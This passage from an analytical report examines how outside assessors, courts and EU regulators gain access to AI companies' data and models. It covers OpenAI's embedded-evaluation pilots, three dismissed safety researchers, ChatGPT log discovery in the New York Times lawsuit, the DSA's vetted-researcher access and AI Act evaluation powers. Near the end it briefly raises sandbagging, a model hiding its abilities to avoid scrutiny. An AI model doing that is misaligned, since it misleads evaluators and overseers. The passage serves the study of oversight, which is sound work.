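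A rule about individual jobs would not cover a company's attempt to buy the reviewing firm itself. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He takes the refusal as a sign of Goodfire's good motives. Even so, a potential buyer has influence over a firm's investors and staff that it would not have over a non-profit, so Goodfire's findings should mention OpenAI's approach.

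### How far the agreements fall short

Critics argue that none of this amounts to the access Altman promised. Von Arx points to the narrow scopes, the limits on talking to staff and the fact that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the messaging service where employees discuss their work. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and their projects but also concludes that the agreements do not meet the pledge.

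Transluce agrees about its own pilot. It says its access is wider than outside evaluators have generally had, but "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". This is stronger evidence than the critics' reading of the announcements, because a reviewer that benefits from OpenAI's goodwill has little reason to understate its access.

OpenAI responds that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations. A spokesperson told NPR that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. She said these were chosen because they matter most for assessing key safety claims.

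The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with pilots. But it does not explain some of the limits, such as the ban on publishing results about internal models, which resembles a clause in OpenAI's contracts from 2025. An assessor might also want to decide for itself which tools matter most, since its first priority could be a problem that OpenAI considers minor.

There are better arguments for stopping short of full employee access. Internal messages contain personal and legal matters that have nothing to do with safety. Anything METR learns at OpenAI adds to what a break-in at METR could expose. "Employee-like" is also a vague measure, since a recruiter and a safety researcher can open very different files. OpenAI could address the privacy problem by letting assessors search only the channels where staff discuss monitoring and incidents, on company machines that log every search. That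 would still give assessors many of the leads they now lack.

The reports will be a better test of these arrangements than the announcements. By 3 December, Apollo's list of publications included no results from its pilot, which was less than three weeks old, and Transluce was just starting. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader and deeper access in early 2027, after the initial six weeks, but have not settled the details. If the second agreement still bars results about internal models and keeps the same controls on staff conversations, it will be hard to attribute those limits to this being a first attempt. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

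### The dismissal of three researchers

An embedded assessor also needs employees who feel safe talking to outsiders. On 1 October, about six weeks before the agreements, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face review, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the attack. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays the Journal's report that they allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

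OpenAI's public explanation was more general. It told CBS News (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*) that an investigation had confirmed that the researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broke the trust its work requires. It later told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of clear violations. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

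The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Balesni said the company had lost trust in him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, and said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

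Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the mailbox for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove that access when she asked. She said she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

In their 8 October letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond their job mandates. They also denied leaking to The Information for an article about Astra. They said the Hugging Face review had no precedent, and that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies while Korbak worked with METR.

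The published evidence is not enough to tell who is right. OpenAI has not said which documents or messages broke which rules, and may have privacy or legal reasons for that. The researchers have given more detail, but they have an interest in the outcome and may not know everything the company found. Both sides could also be sincere, for example if the rules changed during the review and Korbak shared something that he thought his job required but OpenAI regarded as a breach.

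Koch sees the episode as proof that companies cannot police themselves, because OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for allegedly doing so. That goes further than the evidence allows, since the promise never covered employees deciding for themselves what to share. Koch and the two co-authors have worked inside an AI company or help whistleblowers, so they know the risks to staff well but are not neutral. The letter's more modest worry is easier to support. If employees do not know which conversations could get them fired, many will avoid assessors altogether, and reviewers will be unable to tell whether a short answer reflects ignorance or fear.

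Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or give auditors much narrower access. OpenAI kept working with METR. The November agreements give assessors more access than the Hugging Face reviewers had, but less than Altman had promised before the dismissals.

The letter also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The list of approved contacts partly does this, because a researcher on the list knows that talking to Apollo is permitted. The agreement would protect these researchers better if it also specified what they may discuss and ruled out discipline for honest answers within those limits. Employees who are not on the list still have no private way to reach the assessors, even though they may know about a problem that the approved contacts have missed.

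## ChatGPT logs in the New York Times lawsuit

OpenAI could refuse any request from METR, Apollo and its other invited assessors, but a court can overrule a refusal. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on 27 December 2023 for copying millions of Times articles, and publishers including the Daily News, Ziff Davis and the Center for Investigative Reporting brought similar claims. The plaintiffs want to show that OpenAI trained its models on their articles and that ChatGPT repeats them to users. Most of the evidence is in OpenAI's training data and its output logs, which record users' prompts and ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a doctrine in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission.

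During discovery, the stage before a US civil trial, each side must hand over relevant evidence that the other requests, as long as the burden is proportionate to the needs of the case. In the Times lawsuit, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang settles discovery disputes, and District Judge Sidney Stein can set aside her orders if they are clearly wrong or contrary to law. A party that disobeys an order may have to pay the other side's legal fees or lose the right to use certain evidence.

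Discovery can expose a company's secrets to its opponents, so courts usually issue a protective order. It limits who may read confidential material, often to the lawyers and their experts, and forbids them to use it outside the case. When they quote it in court papers, they black it out in the public version, so they can tell the judge what they found but often cannot tell the public.

### A room in San Francisco

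In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently, and offered to let the plaintiffs search it themselves. The publishers, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), say in a motion for sanctions that their lawyers and experts had to travel to a single room in San Francisco and work on laptops that OpenAI supplied. Wang called the arrangement "a very, very tightly controlled environment" and ordered OpenAI to set it up.

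The experts depended on OpenAI to install their software and keep the machines running. In a motion seeking penalties, the plaintiffs say that the first week brought nearly a dozen disruptions, and that OpenAI refused to install some programs and shut down searches in progress. They also say that in November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased all the programs and search results that the plaintiffs had stored on one of the virtual machines (simulated computers that run on larger ones). The plaintiffs do not allege that the erasure was deliberate.

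When a company stops reviewers from taking copies away, it holds the only copies of their work. A daily backup to a second machine in the same room would have protected the experts' results without letting any training data out.

The two sides then spent three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run. According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI had told the court that it could not search its training data efficiently, but nine months later, in June 2025, it gave them the results of earlier searches of that data for their articles. If so, many of the trips to San Francisco were unnecessary.

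### Choosing 20 million conversations

The plaintiffs first asked for output logs in May 2024 and were still arguing with OpenAI a year later about which logs it had to keep. On 13 May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to start keeping, in separate storage, any output logs that it would normally have erased. Deleting a chat therefore no longer guaranteed that it would disappear. Sam Altman publicly attacked the plaintiffs' request as a bad precedent. The duty to keep new logs ended in late September 2025. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI kept deleting logs while the order was in force, and Wang said in February 2026 that OpenAI's compliance was still an open issue.

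OpenAI had kept tens of billions of conversations. In a December memorandum, OpenAI (2025) explained that it compresses old logs, leaving only limited details, such as the date, searchable. The parties therefore agreed to use a sample. The plaintiffs proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, and OpenAI offered up to 20 million. The plaintiffs then asked the court for 120 million before settling for 20 million. In August 2025, they picked the conversations from a list of searchable details that OpenAI had supplied.

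This gave the plaintiffs better protection against a slanted selection than the Hugging Face reviewers had at first, when OpenAI chose their transcripts. OpenAI could not steer the sample towards harmless conversations without tampering with the list. But the list could not include the many conversations that users had already deleted or held in a temporary mode that left no lasting record. The sample also covered only consumer use of ChatGPT. According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI had destroyed nearly all its API logs and said that it did not control business customers' logs.

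### What de-identification leaves behind

OpenAI began to de-identify the sample by removing names, contact details and identifying numbers. In October 2025, the plaintiffs asked for all 20 million conversations, but OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant ones. The plaintiffs accused OpenAI of going back on an agreement. OpenAI said that the parties had never discussed which conversations it would produce.

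De-identification does not remove private facts that do not directly identify anyone, such as an illness, a debt or a company's source code. Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler asks ChatGPT to draft a complaint and mentions a son on dialysis and a job as the village's only night baker. The software would remove the tenant's name and address, but any neighbour would know who wrote it. OpenAI cited a 2006 case in which AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names and two Times reporters identified one of them. AOL's data was public, however, whereas a protective order would cover the chats.

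The best argument for privacy is that the users are not parties to the lawsuit and had no opportunity to object, and almost none of their conversations concern the plaintiffs' articles. OpenAI cited *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which an appeals court rejected an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations without first limiting them to relevant ones. The court added that a protective order could not prevent the initial disclosure. OpenAI also complained that the Times had so far kept its own chat logs out of the case by citing the same kind of private information. But the Times had invoked the legal privilege that protects reporters' work, which most ChatGPT users could not do.

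The plaintiffs needed evidence that only OpenAI held, and had good reason not to let the company they were suing decide which records counted. OpenAI's fair use defence relies partly on the claim that people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to news, and the plaintiffs could test that claim only by looking at conversations that never mentioned news. In a letter to Wang, News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext".

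OpenAI proposed to search the logs using search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of consecutive words that also appear in an article, and to hand over the conversations it found. For the rest, it would supply labels from classifiers, programs that sort conversations by type, so that the plaintiffs could study how people use ChatGPT without reading the chats. This would have exposed far fewer people, but the plaintiffs would have had to trust the labels, much as outside researchers had to trust Dailymotion's "suggestiveness score".

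### Why the judges ordered the full sample

Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 required OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why de-identification and the protective order were inadequate. She also cited a California case, *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers received an entire sample of 5 million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered that sample, so the California court never had to weigh users' privacy. The passage Wang quotes supports this objection because it concerns the publishers' own need for privacy while reviewing the records.

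On 3 December, Wang declined to change her mind. She found that conversations containing the plaintiffs' articles were relevant to their claims, and that the others were relevant to OpenAI's defence. She accepted that users' privacy concerns were sincere but thought three safeguards addressed them: the cut from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, de-identification and the protective order. The article *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* criticises her reliance on anonymisation and notes that the plaintiffs' reply brief was sealed. The public therefore could not read their full answer to OpenAI's narrower proposal.

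Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. According to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026), he found that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the records. He considered the privacy interest weaker than in *Rajaratnam* because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, whereas *Rajaratnam* involved wiretaps of disputed legality. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to order the least burdensome discovery possible.

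ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* describes this as a rejection of the company-run search. The rejection was limited. Stein was reviewing Wang's decision for clear error, so he did not have to decide which method was better. His point about voluntary disclosure is also questionable, because someone who confides in a chatbot has not agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read the conversation.

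### How often a rare output would appear

While arguing for a larger sample, the plaintiffs and their expert had estimated how common the conversations they were looking for might be. Their figures were 0.001% and 0.006%, or 1 and 6 in every 100,000. The number to expect in a sample of n conversations is

n × p,

where p is the share of all conversations that contain such an output. The table applies both rates to the three sample sizes. The last column shows how far chance alone could move the count at the lower rate, with 95% confidence.

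| Sample | Expected at 0.001% | Expected at 0.006% | Margin at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million (agreed) | 200 | 1,200 | ±14% |
| 120 million (requested from the court) | 1,200 | 7,200 | ±6% |
| 1.4 billion (first proposed) | 14,000 | 84,000 | ±2% |

A sample of 20 million is therefore large enough to estimate the overall rate fairly well, but it is much less informative about any one publisher. If a small publisher's articles accounted for 1% of 200 such conversations, the sample would contain two on average, and none about 14% of the time. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works. At these rates, almost none of those works would appear in the sample, whether or not ChatGPT had reproduced them.

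Each side can use the same arithmetic to describe the problem differently. An output that appears in 1 conversation in 100,000 is rare from a user's point of view, but it would appear 100,000 times across 10 billion conversations.

It also provides a better argument against a company-run search than any in Wang's November order. Suppose the sample contains 200 relevant conversations and OpenAI's search misses 40% of them, as EleutherAI's keyword search did for one virus. The plaintiffs would receive 120. They could check for missed conversations by reading a random selection of those OpenAI held back, but the 80 missing ones would be spread among nearly 20 million, so a selection of 10,000 would include none of them 96% of the time. To find what the search missed, the plaintiffs would have to run different searches on the whole sample.

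Remote queries would let them do that without reading everyone's chats, if they could open the matching conversations. They would again depend on machines OpenAI controlled.

### Nineteen billion redactions

Wang refused to pause production while Stein considered the objection, so OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025. An AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation. OpenAI described them as "intentionally robust". At a hearing on 15 January, Wang called the number "mind boggling" and the data "unusable". A week later, OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions, 20 months after the plaintiffs had first asked for logs. The plaintiffs say this version still hid many of their own names and web addresses, which made it harder to search.

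Removing names can destroy the evidence in a case like this, because news articles contain many names. Suppose a tool hides one word in 20 at random. A run of 20 copied words would remain intact only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A search for such runs would probably still catch a long copied passage, which contains many of them, but could easily miss a short one. Matching the conversations against the articles before removing names would avoid the problem. OpenAI says its regular practice is to de-identify conversations before any analysis of their content.

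OpenAI also replaced part of the sample. More than a million of the chosen conversations, about 5%, had disappeared when it went to collect them, and it replaced another 731,402 because of a "processing error". The plaintiffs put the total at 10%, though these two figures add up to about 9%.

Replacing lost conversations does not bias the sample if they resembled the rest. The plaintiffs say that they did not, and that the changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched material from the web to answer a question. Those conversations matter because ChatGPT may have drawn on a news article it had just retrieved. For example, if 10% of the original sample was lost, and those conversations contained copied text ten times as often as the others, the true rate would be 1.9 times the measured one (0.9 + 0.1 × 10). The estimate by the plaintiffs' expert is redacted in their public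 filing, so outsiders cannot tell whether the distortion was close to that large.

### The logs OpenAI already had

During the dispute, the plaintiffs learned more about Project Giraffe, OpenAI's internal work on regurgitation (a model's repetition of its training text). According to the plaintiffs, the project had collected 78 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations by June 2023 and had another set of 10 million. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to block regurgitation.

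In May, OpenAI told the plaintiffs that the set of 78 million logs had been available on the training-data inspection machine since April 2025. The plaintiffs had spent months demanding data that, by OpenAI's account, they could already open, while OpenAI argued against producing it. A protocol for inspecting large collections should require the company to list every dataset and describe its contents.

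In April, the plaintiffs questioned OpenAI's designated witness, Vincent Monaco, under oath for a second time. Wang had found that he was poorly prepared for the first session and that the pattern of objections during it "impeded, delayed and frustrated the fair examination". The plaintiffs say his new testimony showed that OpenAI had long been able to search its data for their articles. On 9 July, they asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, to find that the logs contain substantial copying and to award them legal costs.

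OpenAI opposed the motion in August, accusing the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It also said they had based their request on routine discovery practices and a mischaracterisation of events (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

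Some of OpenAI's statements are compatible with the plaintiffs' evidence, because a company might be able to search 78 million conversations it had already extracted but not tens of billions in compressed storage. It is harder to explain a sworn statement from May 2025 that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching even a large set of decompressed logs for specific content. The public version of the motion hides most of Monaco's testimony, including what the Giraffe tests searched for, so readers cannot settle the question. If the plaintiffs are right, they had good reason to distrust a search run by OpenAI, although most of this evidence emerged after the judges had ruled.

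The plaintiffs forced OpenAI to produce a witness twice, which a voluntary reviewer could not have done, but they needed a legal claim, patience and a great deal of money. By July 2026, they counted at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six settlement conferences. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the Times had spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, including a separate one against Perplexity. In September, OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and Rijo reported on 2 November that the publishers were still waiting for the decision.

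### When the records have to go back

Protective orders usually let lawyers and experts keep confidential material until the case and all appeals are over. They must then return or destroy it and confirm in writing that they have done so. They can generally keep their own court papers, which may quote the records. Users therefore have no fixed date by which their conversations will be gone. The lawsuit is almost three years old. Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the same sample to a group of authors who are suing it, so two sets of lawyers and experts may hold the conversations for years.

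A court can enforce these terms more strongly than a company can under a private agreement, because it can punish a breach as contempt. But if Stein had sided with OpenAI in January and ordered the plaintiffs to return the sample, they would already have had it for three weeks.

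## Access rights in European law

The publishers had to sue OpenAI before they could read ChatGPT's logs. European law offers two other routes, and in both a public authority decides who gets access. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services, lets researchers apply for internal data from the largest platforms and search engines. The AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, examine general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

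Lawmakers drafted the DSA before ChatGPT existed, but it now covers part of the service. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). The designation brings a duty to share data with researchers, which takes effect around the end of 2026 because the DSA gives newly designated services four months to prepare. Researchers might then ask what people searched for, which web pages ChatGPT consulted and what it answered. It is less clear whether the duty extends to conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web.

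### How vetted access works

Under Article 40 of the DSA, researchers apply to the company for data that anyone can see on its service, such as posts. For data that only the company holds, they need a regulator to approve them as "vetted researchers" for a particular project. Ireland's media regulator tells researchers to check whether public data would meet their needs before applying for internal data (Coimisiún na Meán, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*).

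The procedure for internal data is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025):

1. **Application.** The researchers apply through an online portal. They show that they belong to a research organisation and are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, justify the data they want, explain how they will protect it, and promise to publish their results free of charge.
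2. **Vetting.** Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The one in the country where the platform has its EU base decides within 80 working days, unless it gives reasons for needing longer.
3. **Reasoned request.** If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal demand that sets the method of access, the date it starts and the date it ends.
4. **Objection.** Under the DSA, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously weaken its security or the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. The coordinator has 15 days to decide.
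5. **Mediation.** A platform that disagrees with the decision has five working days to request mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator can refuse. If it accepts, the two sides have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and start, and then at most 40 to reach agreement. If they fail, the coordinator's decision stands.
6. **Access.** The platform opens the data and supplies the documentation needed to understand it. It tells the coordinator within three working days when access begins and when it ends.

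If everyone used the full time, these steps would take 145 working days and 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months. Either side in a mediation can also go to court at any point. According to the law firm Matheson in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a platform in Ireland that thinks a researcher is not entitled to any data may have to appeal soon after the request arrives. A researcher who applied the day after an election could study what had happened, but probably too late to warn anyone before the next local vote.

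Researchers could use the data available under Article 40 to answer questions that the LinkedIn trial left open, such as whether the algorithm favoured certain industries. The delegated act's examples of such data include what individual users saw, the data used to personalise recommendations, tests of new features and records of changes to content moderation.

Researchers first have to work out what data a platform holds. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but these need not be complete, and researchers can request data that a catalogue omits. Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS called the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial in a September 2026 keynote, summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Researchers who have never worked at a platform may therefore miss its most useful records.

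### Who sets the conditions

According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), a platform's concerns about commercially sensitive data are a reason to change how researchers get the data, perhaps by adding security measures, but not an automatic reason to refuse a request. The coordinator might let the researchers download less sensitive data and require a secure processing environment for the rest. The platform or another company can run this environment, where researchers analyse the data without receiving a copy.

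The operator of the environment must give each researcher a separate account with access only to the approved data, guard against copying, keep access logs and provide enough computing power for the project. Unless the reasoned request mentions such limits, the platform cannot restrict standard analytical tools or impose deletion rules that would hinder the research. If the delegated act had applied to the publishers' experts in San Francisco, OpenAI would have needed the regulator's agreement to refuse them software.

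The platform can still learn much about the investigation. The coordinator publishes an overview of every reasoned request, including the research topic and the data. This helps other researchers write better applications, but it also alerts the platform's staff. If the platform runs the secure environment, the delegated act does not stop its staff from studying the access logs. A coordinator could reduce this risk by choosing an independent operator for the environment.

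The delegated act also lacks a check for missing records. Platforms have to supply codebooks and lists of changes, but these might not reveal a gap like the one in Facebook's data.

Vetted researchers have more freedom to publish than METR or Apollo Research had under their agreements, because the delegated act gives the platform no right to edit or veto the results. But a coordinator can consider a proposed non-disclosure agreement when it sets the access conditions, so some restrictions could still apply.

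The platform also cannot end the access early on its own. Article 40, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman in *Art. 40 DSA*, requires the coordinator to end it if an investigation finds that the researcher no longer meets the conditions. The platform can report a suspected breach, but the researcher has a right to respond before the coordinator acts. This protects a researcher whose findings embarrass the platform, as long as the coordinator investigates complaints carefully.

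### No approvals by September 2026

These rights have so far produced very little data. Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Weller said in mid-September that they had approved none. By then, the 80 working days had run out for all 49, so coordinators had presumably refused or delayed every application that researchers had not withdrawn.

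*If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes in detail how a request for TikTok data was refused. Goanta and Iamnitchi belonged to a three-person team from two Dutch universities that wanted to study how paid political content spread on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team asked for public posts that TikTok's research tools did not deliver reliably, and for internal data such as reports of rule-breaking posts and moderators' guidelines. It applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026.

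The application failed on five of seven counts. The team had not:

- proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers;
- shown in enough detail that they were independent of commercial interests;
- demonstrated adequate security and confidentiality;
- justified the data and the period it covered;
- explained what it would publish and how it would protect personal data.

All three worked full-time at universities, but they failed to prove their status, partly because their documents were not in an official language of the authority that made the decision. They had expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but learned that the Dutch assessment was a non-binding opinion and that Irish law governed the case.

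Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves and defend the high standard of proof because the data is so sensitive. They advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. The advice is sound but favours universities that can afford such help. The burden also grows with the scope of the research, because a study comparing several platforms needs a separate application for each. Most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator has to handle most of the work.

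Some of the refusals may have been justified, and early applicants had little official guidance. But if a procedure has approved nobody in almost a year, the rights it gives to successful applicants remain untested. For example, no platform has yet had to defend a trade secret claim under it.

Even a successful application may not lead to an ordinary academic paper. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that the researchers could not share the data with anyone outside the team, including a journal's peer reviewers. Those reviewers would be in a similar position to readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic.

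### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined the social media platform X €120 million, its first penalty for breaking the DSA (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). Of that, €40 million was for failures that affected researchers' access to public data. The rest concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and its database of advertisements. The fine did not concern vetted access to internal data, which had become available only weeks earlier.

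The Commission's reasoning became public in January 2026, when a committee of the US House of Representatives released an inconsistently redacted copy of the decision. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, describe how X handled researchers' applications. For the first five months after the duty began in 2023, X had no defined process for assessing them and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7%. Only three employees worked on the applications, all part-time, and X sometimes took more than a month to reply but required researchers to answer within two weeks.

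Anyone could buy equivalent access from X for $5,000 a month, so the data was hardly secret. The Commission found that X could not charge researchers for access without offering an alternative, or reject them because they worked outside the EU or belonged to no institution. It also found that X could not use its terms of service to stop eligible researchers from scraping (collecting public posts with software). The Commission objected to X's limits on how much data researchers could collect, but did not find a breach in how long their access lasted.

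X then had to propose remedies. The Commission accepted its plan on 16 July 2026, although the Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, had judged the plan as a whole insufficient, mainly because its audit arrangements were weak. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will give eligible researchers free access, process their applications faster and stop banning them from scraping. It has six months to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit.

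The case shows that the Commission will punish a platform for obstructing researchers, but that it acts slowly. It published its preliminary findings in July 2024, about two and a half years before the deadline for the changes. A company that wanted to hide an awkward record until people lost interest might accept a fine in exchange for that delay. In October 2025, the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data.

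### The AI Office's power to inspect models

Under the AI Act, outside researchers cannot apply for access to a model in this way. Article 92 instead lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, evaluate a model if the company's documents do not show whether the company is obeying the Act. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

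The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, and can ask for source code. It must state its reasons and set a deadline. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, provided they are independent of AI companies. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of the reviewers whom AI companies invited had comparable leverage. But the Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market, so this power might not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

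Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and everyone who works on an evaluation to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. Deletion could make a disputed finding harder to recheck. Article 92 does not require the Office to publish its evaluation, so even a review with much stronger access could leave the public with little evidence.

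The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and under its timetable the evaluation power and the related fines took effect a year later. The amendments of July 2026 postponed a separate part of the Act, the duties for high-risk AI systems such as those that help decide whom to hire.

### What "appropriate" access means

Companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code calls for companies to give outside evaluators of the most advanced models "appropriate" access, information and time. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) aim to define "appropriate" more concretely.

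Under the Code, once a model is released, evaluators should be able to test the versions with the fewest safety measures and read their chains of thought. Evaluation teams should also receive the system prompt, training data, test sets and earlier results where these are relevant to the risk and the method. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Companies have often given much less. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Neither case proves a breach, because the Code allows exceptions.

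According to Charnock and colleagues, access can count as appropriate under the Code if it follows "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. In January 2026 they proposed an access level for each term, with each level including everything in the one below it.

| | AL1: best practice | AL2: state of the art | AL3: more innovative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries; raw chain of thought; copies from different stages of training; versions without safety training; safety filters on or off | Further training on the evaluator's data; control over how the model chooses words; the probability of each word; the filters' responses | Activations and other internal computation; further training towards a goal the evaluator sets; direct tests of the filters |
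| Training data | Topics included and excluded; subjects covered by safety training | Nothing more | Detailed contents; how the company selected and cleaned the data |
| Other information | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions; statements about internal tests; design and performance of safeguards | Detailed test methods; settings used when the model runs | Full internal test reports and transcripts; exact filter thresholds; staff access rules |
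| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| When it might suit | A minor update, or a new model with low risk to society | A significant jump in capabilities | A step change in capabilities, a release that depends on the results, or tools that can protect the model's secrets |

These levels would make an access agreement much clearer than the label "black-box" would. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count a model's reasoning as grey-box material, for example, whereas Charnock and colleagues include the raw chain of thought at AL1. An agreement that promised AL1 would therefore cover the raw chain of thought.

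Deciding which level a model needs is harder. A company is supposed to choose AL1 for a new low-risk model, but evaluators may need deeper access to find out whether the risk is low. Sandbagging makes this worse, because a model that hides its abilities would appear to need less scrutiny. A safer rule would start every new model at AL2 and allow AL1 only for minor updates. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly feasible for companies.

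The levels also depend heavily on what companies were already willing to share. AL2 adds nothing on training data because no leading company appeared to have disclosed more than AL1 requires. Yet in the auditing experiments, training data was one of the most useful things an auditor could have. If companies' reluctance to share something keeps it out of "the state of the art", they can keep the standard low by all refusing to share it. The standard can also rise when practice improves. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, but by November OpenAI had agreed to let Goodfire study its models' internals.

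Time is the least developed part of the proposal. Charnock and colleagues say that AL1 leaves evaluators too little time to design their own tests and that AL2 gives them longer, but both levels have the same minimum of 20 business days. They also note that detailed information is of little use to evaluators without time to read it. Each level could therefore state how many expert working days it assumes, so that a company could not meet AL3 by delivering thousands of pages too late for evaluators to read them.

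Charnock and colleagues based the levels on public information and their own reading of the Code, and they accept that others may interpret it differently. A company therefore cannot assume that AL1 would satisfy the AI Office. The levels are also designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, so even AL3 covers records of a company's tests but not its logs of real use, such as the repairs agent's 6,200 transcripts.

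## Proposed standards for access agreements

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary and leaves many terms of a review open, so companies and reviewers usually negotiate a new contract each time. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the public rarely sees these contracts, and developers can substantially influence when a review happens, what it covers and what the reviewer publishes. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member companies use outside assessors where they consider it appropriate.

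Common terms would save time. Small reviewers could ask for clauses that larger ones had already obtained, and readers could see which of the usual conditions a company had refused.

### AEF-1 and conflicts of interest

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, wrote AEF-1 to set minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR used AEF-1 for the Frontier Risk Report.
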